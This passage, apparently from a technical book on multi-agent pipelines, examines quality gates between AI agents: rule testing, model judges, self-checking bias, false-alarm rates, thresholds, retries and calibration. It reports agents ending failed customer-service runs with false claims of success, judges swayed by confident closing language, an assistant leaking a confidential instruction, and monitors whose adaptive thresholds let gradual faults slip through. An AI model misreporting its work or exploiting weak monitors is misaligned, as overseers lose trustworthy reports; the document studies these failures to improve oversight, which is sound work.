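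An evaluation of a gate has to establish whether a fault was present in the output at the handoff, and whether the gate stopped the run because of that fault. It also needs sound outputs, including unusual ones such as denied claims and empty lists, to check that the gate passes them. The easiest way to do both is to test the gate on saved outputs whose correct verdicts are already known. No agent can then repair the fault before it reaches the gate, and each rule can run separately.

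In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested each rule before allowing it to block an agent's work. They built 278 candidate rules for 87 tasks that involved using tools and producing files. On average, they tested each rule on two cases it should accept, three it should reject, one with malformed or missing data, and one in which the checking software itself failed. Only the 250 rules that gave the expected result in every case were allowed to block work.

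With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, the system preserved 96.8% of the tasks the agent had completed correctly without it. Removing the requirement to pass the test first lowered this to 90.3%, a difference of about four tasks out of 62, and lowered overall success from 85.1% to 79.3%. Without the requirement, the system accepted wrong results in 5.7% of runs instead of 6.9%, a difference of only one task.

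Differences of a few tasks could be partly due to chance. The experiment also tested agents working alone, with feedback that helped them repair their mistakes, so it doesn't measure what the same rules would do in a chain. The differences are still in the expected direction, since a rule that fails on simple examples will probably reject some sound work too.

A rule that passes the test can still be unsafe in some cases, because the person who writes the rule often chooses the examples too. Someone who forgets about denied claims when writing a payout rule will probably forget them when testing it. Elina recommends first running a new contract on live work in the mode that only records problems, so that the organisation can see what the gate would have stopped before it turns on blocking.

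## Quality gates that use a model as judge

Some checks at a handoff depend on what the text means, so fixed rules can't make them. If a customer emails "same as last time, but skip the small ones", a rule can check that the intake agent recorded a customer number and some quantities, but not that it recorded the right filters. Rules also can't tell whether a summary is faithful to its source, or whether a plan's steps would answer the question if each one succeeded. A person could make these checks, and so can a judge model, which costs much less but makes mistakes of its own.

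### From output to verdict

The program that runs the judge first collects the judge's input, which can be the output alone, the output with its sources, or the result of running the work again. A judge given the customer's email beside the intake record, for example, might detect that "12 filters" should be 12 boxes. If the output is a spreadsheet or code, the gate can run it and give the judge the result.

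The judge then answers one or more questions about the output. A broad question such as "Is this order right?" leaves the judge to decide what counts as right, so many developers write a list of yes-or-no criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models' verdicts with human labels on 2,458 such criteria. A model's score was the average of two figures, the share of satisfied criteria it accepted and the share of unsatisfied criteria it rejected. The top scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on the much longer logs of coding agents. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as reliable as people.

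A judge can misapply even a narrow criterion. In one example, based on a real case, a coding assistant refused to reveal a secret key but quoted a confidential instruction while refusing. The judge was asked whether the assistant had kept its instructions confidential, and it wrongly answered yes because the assistant had protected the key.

Finally, the program turns the judge's reply into a decision. If the reply is a score, somebody has to choose the cut-off, and statistical methods can help. If it is a verdict, the program has to read it reliably. STORM's topic check, for example, misread a lower-case "no" as approval. The judge can also give reasons, which help whoever has to repair the output.

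In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules for this last step. Their judge checks whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, and marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The run passes if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise the judge abstains. A gate that can abstain needs a rule for what happens to the job when it does. Holding the job for a person to review makes sense before a payment, but might waste time on a routine summary.

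### What the judge can check against

A check compares the output with a source of truth, such as a price list, the customer's email or a second calculation. It can't catch a wrong output that agrees with that source.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes a check with a strong source of truth. It is used in Leni, a business-analysis agent sold by Dastidar's company, which edits spreadsheets with Claude Opus 4.6. The editing tool writes formulas but doesn't calculate them, so the model doesn't receive their results. The gate recalculates the whole workbook in LibreOffice. A small model trained for the purpose then compares the new values with the task and flags discrepancies for the large model to fix. The check caught formulas whose results differed from those the large model had assumed.

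At the other extreme, a model rereads its own answer with nothing new to compare it with. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six vision models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, since it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. These were small models on difficult images, and a leading model would probably do better on an invoice. But the problem applies more widely, because when a model misreads an image or an email, checking the answer requires the same skill that just failed.

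Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that checking improved results most on mathematics and logic puzzles, and less on questions of fact. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid row by row, but a model can check a fact from memory only if it knows the fact.

Better evidence can improve a judge's decisions even if the model stays the same. Sun and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash both to do the tasks and to judge them. One judge assessed the supplied observations in a single pass, while the VeriCUA judge could also inspect files and databases on the machine. Such inspection can catch an edited document that looks right on screen but was never saved. On Android phone tasks, the VeriCUA judge accepted half as many failed runs and more of the successful ones. It also made more checks, which may explain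 some of the gain.

A strong source of truth doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. In Dastidar's test, the check flagged only 8 of 40 faulty workbooks, though it raised no false alarms on 357 sound ones. Recalculation shows what a formula produces, but the small model still has to judge whether the user wanted that result. Errors in that judgement may explain many of the misses, but Dastidar has not yet analysed them individually.

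The check led to six successful repairs in 400 tasks, raising the success rate from 89.75% to 91.25%. The bare model's success rate was 80.25%, so the check accounts for 1.5 points of an 11-point gain. The other 9.5 came from better instructions and the rest of the surrounding software, including a step where the model validated its own work. This is a vendor's test of its own product, and the bare model's figure comes from a public leaderboard rather than a matched run. Even so, six repairs with no observed false alarms is a good result for a check that adds little overhead.

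### How often judges are wrong

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a much simpler judge on simulated customer service for an online shop. After each run, the model that had done the work read at most the last eight messages, cut to 300 characters each, and judged whether the task was complete. It had no access to the shop's database or to the verdict of the separate program that scored the result. The judge rejected 83 of 137 invalid runs (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). This cut the share of all runs that were wrong but accepted from 57% to 21%.

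A model can also write a program that does the judging. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checking programs for 222 agent tasks, then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions the models hadn't seen. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones.

The table shows results from these studies, converted into catch rates and false-alarm rates. An abstention by VeriCUA counts as a rejection. If the checking program failed to accept a valid solution for any reason, that counts as a false alarm.

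| Study and task | Check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, retail | Same model reads the last messages | 61% | 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues, airline | Same model reads the last messages | 61% | 41% |
| Sun and colleagues, phone | Single-pass judge | 85% | 30% |
| Sun and colleagues, phone | VeriCUA, with access to the machine | 92% | 12% |
| Sun and colleagues, desktop | Single-pass judge | 72% | 25% |
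| Sun and colleagues, desktop | VeriCUA, with access to the machine | 86% | 29% |
| Dastidar, spreadsheets | Small model reads recalculated values | 20% | 0% |
| Yin and colleagues, mixed tasks | Program written by GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 33% |

The airline figures come from only 58 runs, 17 of them correct, so the 41% is very uncertain. Differences between tasks also make it risky to rank the checks. But most of the false-alarm rates would be a serious problem in a chain that usually works. The retail judge was right in 84% of its rejections, largely because 60% of the runs were invalid. At the first handoff of the invoice chain, where only 5% of outputs are faulty, the same rates would catch 30 of the 50 faulty orders and stop about 165 of the 950 sound ones.

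In the retail study, the judge added about 0.8 cents per run, which would be $8 a day for 1,000 orders. But releasing the wrongly stopped orders would take a person five and a half hours a day, at two minutes each. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, on tasks that changed the shop's records, the judge was worth about $0.96 per run if accepting a wrong result costs $2, and about $97 if it costs $200. Their estimate leaves out human review and the cost of withholding correct work, which could easily outweigh the benefit at the lower figure. The judge also ran after the agent had finished, so a rejection didn't undo any refund the agent had already issued.

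A judge that reads only the conversation has particular trouble detecting confident but false claims of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service runs from the same benchmark and found that about 47% of failed retail runs ended with a false claim of success. Five judge models then scored a sample of false and real successes from three service domains. In random pairs of one false and one real success, the best combination of judge and prompt scored the false one as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise that maximum. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the work was done.

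Zhang and colleagues' judge did somewhat better than this, probably because in some of the invalid runs it judged, the agent admitted that it couldn't help. Those runs are much easier to reject.

Advani also trained a simple word-frequency classifier on runs with known outcomes. It ranked the pair correctly 83% of the time on tasks it hadn't seen. This may suit a company with plenty of labelled runs, but the classifier might need retraining when the agents change, because it learns how today's agents write.

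### Judges that reject everything

In VerifierBench, most false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. These programs accounted for 88% to 96% of the false rejections in detailed records for nine of the models. In one banking task, the model that wrote the program left a harmless lookup off the list of permitted tools. All nine correct test solutions used the lookup, so the program rejected them all.

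A single correct output would expose such a program. Yin and colleagues examined 16 of the programs that had wrongly rejected solutions. Eight had never accepted a correct example in the model's tests. The other eight had, but only examples that shared the program's mistaken assumption. In one coding task, the test solution changed a file that the program allowed, while other valid solutions changed a file that it prohibited. Fixed rules have the same weakness when their author also chooses the test cases.

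Checks that come with established benchmarks have faults too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of defects in the original material. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### Does the judge need to be a different model?

Developers often recommend that one model write the output and another judge it. The argument has four premises:

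1. Some faulty outputs reach the gate because the author, the model that wrote them, made a mistake without noticing.
2. A judge catches such a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one while checking.
3. A judge built on the author's base model often makes the same one.
4. A different model makes it less often.

Suppose, for example, that the judge rereads each customer's email and misreads 5% of them, just as the intake agent does. If their mistakes are independent, the judge flags 47 or 48 of the day's 50 faulty orders. It also wrongly flags 47 or 48 of the 950 sound orders because it misreads those emails. If the judge instead misreads the same 50 emails in the same way as the intake agent, it catches no faulty orders and raises no false alarms, so the gate would seem from the outside to be working perfectly.

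Good evidence supports the third premise. Jin and colleagues had six models each judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that judging helped least when a model checked itself and most when the judge came from another model family. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted.

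The Leni test supports the same conclusion, but much more weakly. When Dastidar replaced the small checking model with the large model that had written the spreadsheets, the number of rescued tasks fell from 6 to 2. Each figure comes from a single run, and the difference of four tasks out of 400 is one percentage point. Dastidar advises treating differences below about three points as unresolved. The small model also had special training in comparing spreadsheet values. Separating the effect of that training from the effect of independence would require a third judge, a large general model that hadn't written the spreadsheets.

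A judge on the same base model can still be useful. The retail judge was the author's own model, and it still caught 61% of the invalid runs. The VeriCUA judge shared its base model with the agent, and improved when it had access to the machine. Jin and colleagues made self-checking more effective by asking a narrower question. In their method, the model solves the problem again and turns any disagreement between the two answers into a specific visual test, such as whether a mark is on the left or the right. A fresh session examines the image without seeing either answer, and another decides which answer the observation supports. This lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the first answer. So the third premise is true as a tendency, but new evidence or a different question can change which errors the same model misses.

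The fourth premise is weaker than it sounds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one text follows from another. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation φ, the judges are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. On the main set of questions φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, two judges would be equivalent to about 1.4. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a similar problem and finds that mixing model families doesn't by itself make the errors independent.

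Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree, so judges may share fewer errors when checking a clear-cut invoice. The study also compared judges with one another, not with an author. Still, models that make the same mistakes when judging probably share some with the author too. A more capable author may also be harder to judge. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that strong models make fewer obvious slips, but their wrong answers are more coherent and judges accept them more readily.

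For the invoice chain, this suggests giving the judge the customer's email and having it extract the quantity and unit without seeing the intake record. A fixed rule can then compare the judge's answer with the record. The judge can't simply adopt the intake agent's answer, as the second agents did in Gong and colleagues' experiment. But the same model might still misread the email in the same way, so a different model is most likely to help here, provided it reads orders about as well. A different model that reads only the intake record would help little, because the evidence of the mistake is in the email.

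### Running the rules first

Pipelines commonly run fixed rules first and call the judge only when the rules can't decide. The rules reject an order with no quantity, and they can accept one whose quantity and unit match the customer's web form. Only orders that arrived as free text go to the judge. This saves little in model fees, since each call costs less than a cent. The greater benefit is that the judge can't wrongly reject orders the rules have already accepted.

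*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested a gate in which a model judged only the outputs that had passed a set of rules, using questions that required several searches. The rules rejected 24 outputs, and the agent replaced eight of them with outputs that passed. The judge rejected three, and the agent replaced one. The pilot had 47 runs on five questions and used a small model that rarely produced fluent wrong answers, the kind of error a judge is meant to catch. In informal runs with larger models, the judge rejected unsupported answers that had passed every rule. The split of rejections between rules and judge would therefore probably be different in a chain built on current models.

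In one case, the judge caught an agent that had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. Afoud and Wu could then check for this error with three lines of code. They recommend running a judge during development and turning any error it catches repeatedly into a rule. The rule is free to run, and it keeps working if the provider changes the judge model.

A judge also checked whether a plan's steps would answer the question if each succeeded. It rejected all five plans it was given, typically because the plan didn't guarantee that a search would find the right person. No plan can guarantee that, so rewriting the plan didn't help, and after a fixed number of attempts the system worked without one. Without that fallback, the judge would have blocked every question. Working without a plan happened to do no harm, because only 1 of the 12 runs that followed a plan was correct, compared with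 12 of the 15 that didn't.

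## Setting a gate's threshold and counting its false alarms

A threshold is the point where a gate starts rejecting outputs. If a judge model rates each output from 0 to 100, for example, the operator might reject everything below 70. A contract rule also has a threshold if it tolerates some error, such as the 5% the invoice chain's gate allows on prices. A stricter threshold usually catches more faults but also stops more sound work, so the best setting depends on how often the agents go wrong and how serious missed faults and false alarms are.

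### How many flags are right

Suppose each gate in the invoice chain has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, the gate at the first handoff flags 40 of the day's 50 faulty outputs and 47.5 of the 950 sound ones, so about 46% of its flags are correct. If the company switches to a better model that goes wrong on only 1% of orders, the same gate flags 8 faulty outputs and 49.5 sound ones, and only about 14% of its flags are correct.

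False alarms also add up along the chain. If three gates each flag 5% of sound jobs and their errors are independent, 14.3% of fully sound jobs set off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³). With ten gates it would be 40%. To keep the total at 5%, each gate's false-alarm rate would have to be 1.7% with three gates, or 0.5% with ten. If the gates wrongly flag the same unusual jobs, fewer jobs are affected in total, but each of them gets several flags.

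Published tests can hide this problem because they often include far more failures than a working system would produce. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of a detector's flags were right, but 87% of the test runs had failed. The paper notes that at realistic failure rates most of the flags would be false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, similarly concludes that language models are useful as checkers mainly where faults are common or where a person filters out the false alarms.

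### When a false alarm does damage

A false alarm costs little if a person glances at the output and releases it. It costs much more if the system "corrects" a sound output and breaks it. Dastidar gives a formula that includes both repairs and damage:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here p is the chance that an agent's output is sound, and p′ is the chance that it is sound after the gate has acted. The false-alarm rate is f, and b is the chance that a needless correction does damage. The catch rate is c, and r is the chance that the system repairs a flagged fault, which is separate from the chance that a downstream agent repairs a fault unprompted. The first term covers sound outputs that remain sound after the gate acts, and the second covers faulty outputs that the gate catches and the system repairs.

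With r = 0.75 and b = 0.2, each gate in the invoice chain raises the share of sound outputs from 95% to 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 97.05%. The payment agent has no gate after it, so the chain succeeds on 0.9705³ × 0.95 of jobs, or 86.8%, compared with 81.5% without gates. If every false alarm ruins a sound output (b = 1), each gate lowers the share to 93.25%, and the chain succeeds on 77.0% of jobs.

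The gates break even when the repairs equal the damage:

(1 − p)cr = pfb

With these numbers, 0.03 = 0.0475b, so b is 0.63. The company can change b by changing how it handles flagged outputs. If the gate cancels the job and nobody reviews it, every false alarm loses a sound job and b is 1. If the agent tries again, b is roughly the chance that the new attempt is wrong, though feedback about a fault that doesn't exist could raise that chance.

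A useful gate can also become harmful when the agents improve. With b at 0.2, the gates help only if more than 1.6% of the agents' outputs are faulty. At a fault rate of 1%, the chain would succeed on 96.1% of jobs without gates and 94.9% with them. A company that upgrades its model should therefore test its gates again, even if they worked well before.

In Dastidar's spreadsheet test, c was about 0.20, r was about 0.75 and f was zero. By the formula, a check with no false alarms can't do harm, but the data are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1%. The estimate of r rests on only eight flagged faults. By the same formula, catching and repairing every missed fault would add up to 8 percentage points to the success rate, while repairing every fault the check already flagged would add only 0.5.

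In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage corrections do. They trained a small critic model to predict, during a run, whether an agent would fail. Given one sample from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failed run as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

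On questions that required combining several facts, the undo method lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.0% and Qwen-3-8B's from 57.0% to 53.3%, and left GLM-4.7's unchanged at 70.3%. The critic was somewhat less accurate on MiniMax-M2.1, but this agent differed from the others mainly in how rarely it recovered from an interruption. Even a perfect critic would have added only 4 to 8 points.

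The interventions did help on a simulated household task where the agents usually failed. The warning method raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention, then counting the failures it turned into successes and the successes it turned into failures. The test is sensible, but 50 jobs from a chain that usually works would include very few failures to repair. The company could add saved faulty outputs to measure repairs and use ordinary jobs to measure damage.

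The experiment interrupted single agents while they worked. A gate at a handoff acts on a finished output, so it probably disrupts an agent's reasoning less. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a check's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether acting on its flags will help.

### Retrying until the gate accepts

When a gate rejects an output, a common response is to rerun the agent until the gate accepts one. This works well on easy jobs. Suppose the agent produces a sound output on 95% of attempts, and the gate accepts 95% of sound outputs and 20% of faulty ones. Each attempt then has a 90.25% chance (0.95 × 0.95) of producing a sound output that the gate accepts, and a 1% chance (0.05 × 0.20) of producing a faulty one that it accepts. Only 1.1% of accepted outputs are faulty.

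On a hard job where the agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, a single attempt has a 19% chance of a sound result, a 16% chance of a faulty one and a 65% chance of no result. After up to ten attempts, the chances are about 54%, 45% and 1%. About 46% of accepted outputs are wrong however many times the agent tries. Retrying therefore produces more sound results, but it also turns many visible failures into silent ones.

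*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the general formula for the chance of ending with a right answer within N attempts. It is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that the gate accepts an attempt. As N grows, this approaches a/s, the share of accepted outputs that are right. The formula assumes that attempts at the same job are independent.

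An average success rate can hide the hard jobs. Suppose one order in 16 is hard, and the intake agent gets hard orders right only 20% of the time but all others right every time. Its average is still 95%, but retrying each order until it is accepted leaves about 29 wrong orders a day instead of 11. Iyengar shows the same effect in real data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, solved maths problems on an average of 27% of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them at least once. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

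A rejection is a sign that the job may be hard. In the same example, an order has a 46% chance of being hard after one rejection and a 92% chance after two in a row, so it makes sense to allow one retry and send the order to a person if that is also rejected.

Retrying is even worse if the gate always rejects certain correct answers. One of Maat's rules rejected every correct payout of €0. A rule like that will keep rejecting the right answer until the agent produces a wrong one that passes.

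Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested retries on programming tasks. They accepted a program if it passed a basic set of tests, then used a much larger set to check whether it was correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, so some weak models couldn't match one attempt by a stronger model even with unlimited retries. When the researchers added a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. In the hard job above, even the first attempt loses money on average if a wrong result costs more than about 1.2 times what a right one is worth.

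Adding judges doesn't necessarily remove the limit. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judge models. A majority vote on those problems accepted more right answers, but the number of wrong answers it accepted rose by a larger factor, so a smaller share of the accepted answers was right. This didn't happen on a set of science questions.

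### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose a person can review a flagged order for $2 and always decides correctly. The table compares three invented thresholds for the same judge on 1,000 orders, 50 of them faulty. Each cost includes the reviews and the faults that get through.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Daily cost if a miss costs $5 | If it costs $10 | If it costs $50 |
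|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 0% | 0 | $250 | $500 | $2,500 |
| Lenient | 50% | 1% | 34.5 | $194 | $319 | $1,319 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 87.5 | $225 | $275 | $675 |
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 237.5 | $488 | $500 | $600 |

Each threshold is the cheapest at one of the three miss costs. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one catches 7.5 more faults but adds 150 reviews, so each extra fault costs $40 to catch. That is worthwhile if a miss costs $50 but not if it costs $10. If only 1% of orders were faulty, the same move would cost $200 per extra fault caught.

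If the judge gives a reliable probability that an output is faulty, the gate should flag the output when that probability exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. Above that threshold, the average cost of letting the output through, which is the probability times the cost of a miss, is higher than the fixed cost of a review. With a $2 review and a $50 miss, the threshold is 4%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of the chance of being right. If an error costs four times as much as a review, an agent should ask a person whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

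A model's stated confidence is often a poor estimate of its chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and inferred the models' confidence from how often they asked for help. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. An agent that overstates its chance of being right by 10 points effectively uses a threshold of 65% instead of 75%. The operator can correct for this by checking how often saved outputs with a given score were sound.

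The models also differed in how accurate a prediction had to be before they acted on it. When told the likely accuracy, GPT-5-mini asked for help half the time at 53%, and GPT-5-nano at 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini the costs and letting it reason longer raised its share of cost-optimal decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. It is safer to have the judge supply only a score and let ordinary code apply the threshold, since comparing two numbers doesn't require a language model.

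The number of reviewers can limit the choice of threshold more than the costs do. If the company's staff can review only 60 orders a day, the middle threshold sends them about 27 too many, and either orders wait or staff start approving them without looking. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold based on the number of alerts a team can handle.

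### Thresholds based on an average score

A threshold set at the average score of a sample of bad outputs misses many bad outputs, because individual scores fall on both sides of the average. *WORKFLOWPERTURB* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on workflows, which are lists of steps and the order in which to carry them out. The study grew out of running a Microsoft system that turns troubleshooting guides into workflows. Whenever the model or its instructions changed, engineers had to decide whether a new workflow was still as good as the approved one.

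The researchers made nine altered versions of each of 4,973 approved workflows. They deleted, merged, or reworded 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps, keeping the meaning the same when they reworded. Then they scored how closely each version matched the original. With 30% of the steps deleted, typically two out of six, the average score for matching structure was 0.76 out of 1. They set the gate to flag anything below 0.75.

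The gate flagged 58.4% of these versions and 99.7% of the versions with half the steps deleted, so its misses were concentrated near the threshold. It also flagged 21.5% of the versions with half the steps harmlessly reworded, mostly because the software that paired up the steps failed to match some of them. A separate gate for step order flagged 21.0% of the mildly merged versions, which it was supposed to let through.

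Kanda and colleagues suggest three adjustments. A team that fears outages can raise the threshold, and one with too many false alarms can lower it. The gate can also require two different scores to be low before it flags anything, which reduces false alarms but usually misses more faults. Finally, a team can repeat the exercise on its own workflows, which is especially useful because the team can then choose a threshold from the spread of scores for its own good and bad outputs.

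The study compared workflows with approved originals but didn't run them, so a low score doesn't prove that a workflow would fail. Most handoffs also have no approved original to compare with. But the problem with averages applies to any score. To catch 90% of a certain kind of fault, the team should find the threshold that catches 90% of the examples and then check how many sound outputs it would stop.

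### Checking a run after every step

A gate can also use the scores from earlier handoffs. Three slightly low scores in a row may be good evidence that a job is going wrong, even if no single score is low enough to stop it. But checking after every step gives a sound job more chances for a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, a sound ten-step job has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, the same as a job that passes through ten gates.

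Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, developed a method that limits the false-alarm rate for the whole run. It starts with a set of finished runs that somebody has labelled as successful or failed, with a score from a judge or similar model after each step. The method then works as follows:

1. Split the labelled runs into two halves.
2. On one half, learn how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. This is the likelihood ratio.
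3. On the other half, calculate the ratio after every step of each successful run and record the highest value it reaches.
4. Set a limit that few of these highest values exceed.
5. Stop a new run as soon as its ratio passes the limit.

In step 2, the researchers train a simple statistical model for each step to estimate the chance of success from the scores so far. They convert this estimate into a ratio by correcting for how common success is. Suppose 80% of runs succeed, but a run with these scores has only a 50% chance. The odds of failure have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, so the ratio is 4, meaning these scores are four times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

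The researchers set the limit from real runs because the ratio is only an estimate. If it were exact, the limit could come from theory and steps 3 and 4 would be unnecessary, since the ratio would reach 20 in at most 5% of successful runs, however long they are. Using the highest value in each run accounts for repeated checking, because a run sets off a false alarm only if its highest value passes the limit.

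The operator chooses a maximum false-alarm rate, α, and the acceptable chance, δ, that an unlucky sample lets the true rate exceed it. Setting the limit takes at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs. With 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), a 5% false-alarm rate requires 45 successful runs, and a 1% rate at the same confidence requires 230. With only 45 runs, the limit for the 5% rate is the highest value in the sample, which is cautious and may miss many failures. The operator also needs a separate set of successful and failed runs to learn the ratio. The invoice chain produces enough jobs for this in a day, but somebody has to check which ones were right.

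Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, three of maths problems and three of other questions. It kept the false-alarm rate within the chosen maximum on all six. Among the methods that did so, it generally caught the most failures. The table shows the results on one of the question sets, with the maximum false-alarm rate set at 40%.

| Method | Failed runs caught | False-alarm rate |
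|---|---|---|
| Stop when the raw score falls below 0.40 | 84% | 60% |
| Calibrated limit on the raw score | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

Few companies would accept a 31% false-alarm rate, so the comparison is more useful than the figures. The scores came from weak judges, which ranked a successful run above a failed one only 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset. Calibration can limit a weak judge's false alarms, but it can't make the judge better at telling successful runs from failed ones.

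Stopping runs early also reduced computation. On one set of maths problems, the method used 84% of the original tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because the method stopped some runs that would have succeeded.

When the scores are better, a simpler method may do almost as well. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the raw score. The single threshold caught a similar share of wrong maths answers and caught them earlier, about halfway through the solution. One variant of E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit on one model at the 5% and 10% settings, although the variant with the calibrated limit did not. The quality of the score made more difference than the choice of method. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, scores from a separate checking model caught over 90% of wrong answers,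 while the answering model's own word probabilities caught about half. For a chain with three handoffs, it would be reasonable to try the single threshold first.

Another option is to use rules that a person can read. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns combinations of simple warning signs, such as an agent repeating an earlier action and getting an error. Each warning raises a running total of evidence, each step without one lowers it, and the system stops the run when the total passes a limit. With a small model repairing software, this saved 34% of tokens but stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The share of finished runs that were right rose only from 18.3% to 21.6%, so the main benefit was the saving in tokens.

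### When new jobs differ from the calibration runs

All these guarantees assume that new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A new model, a new kind of customer or a new document format can break that assumption. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a gate based on text similarity, with a threshold that had produced no false alarms on 192 sound replies from each of two models. When the wording of the requests and the format of the sources changed, the gate flagged 7.8% of one model's sound replies and 35.9% of the other's. For one of the models, the strict threshold had also reduced the number of real faults caught from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

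*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar failure with a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. The threshold was meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but the false-alarm rate on new cases was 18.7%. If the new cases had been like the old ones, a result that bad would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time.

An operator can keep the threshold up to date by continuing to check some outputs. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a gate with two thresholds. It accepts outputs with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the rest to a trusted checker. It also sends the checker a random sample of the outputs it accepted or rejected, and adjusts the thresholds when the error rates drift from their targets. Without the sample of accepted outputs, the operator would have no regular way to discover misses.

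Adjusting the threshold automatically so that the gate always flags, say, 5% of outputs takes less work, but it can hide a real decline. If the pricing agent slowly gets worse, the threshold loosens to keep the number of flags steady, and more faulty prices get through. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this weakness is inherent in the method, because a monitor that adapts to harmless gradual change will also adapt to a fault that looks like harmless change.

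## Where along the chain to check

The second premise in the argument for checking between agents is that an error is easier to catch soon after it arises than at the end of the chain. *The Hallucination Snowball* tests this on four agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from a company's filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a short narrative, and a reviewer checks the narrative for consistency. Each agent after the researcher sees only the text from the agent before it, not the filings.

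In the paper's example, the researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes the rise to "significant cost headwinds", and the reviewer approves the report because it is internally consistent.

### Altered figures in a financial report

The study ran the chain on 140 questions and altered 346 figures in the first agent's output, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. It then checked each agent's output for these errors with a GPT-4o judge, which looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, and with a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

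| Output of | Found by the GPT-4o judge | Found by the number matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Nearly all of the decline came while the agents were turning raw figures into calculations and then into prose. The reviewer made few changes, and the rates barely moved at that stage.

The table may overstate how much harder the errors became to detect. In a later run without checks, only 60.7% of the altered figures were still in the final report. If altered figures also dropped out of the text in this experiment, the judge and the matcher had fewer errors to find.

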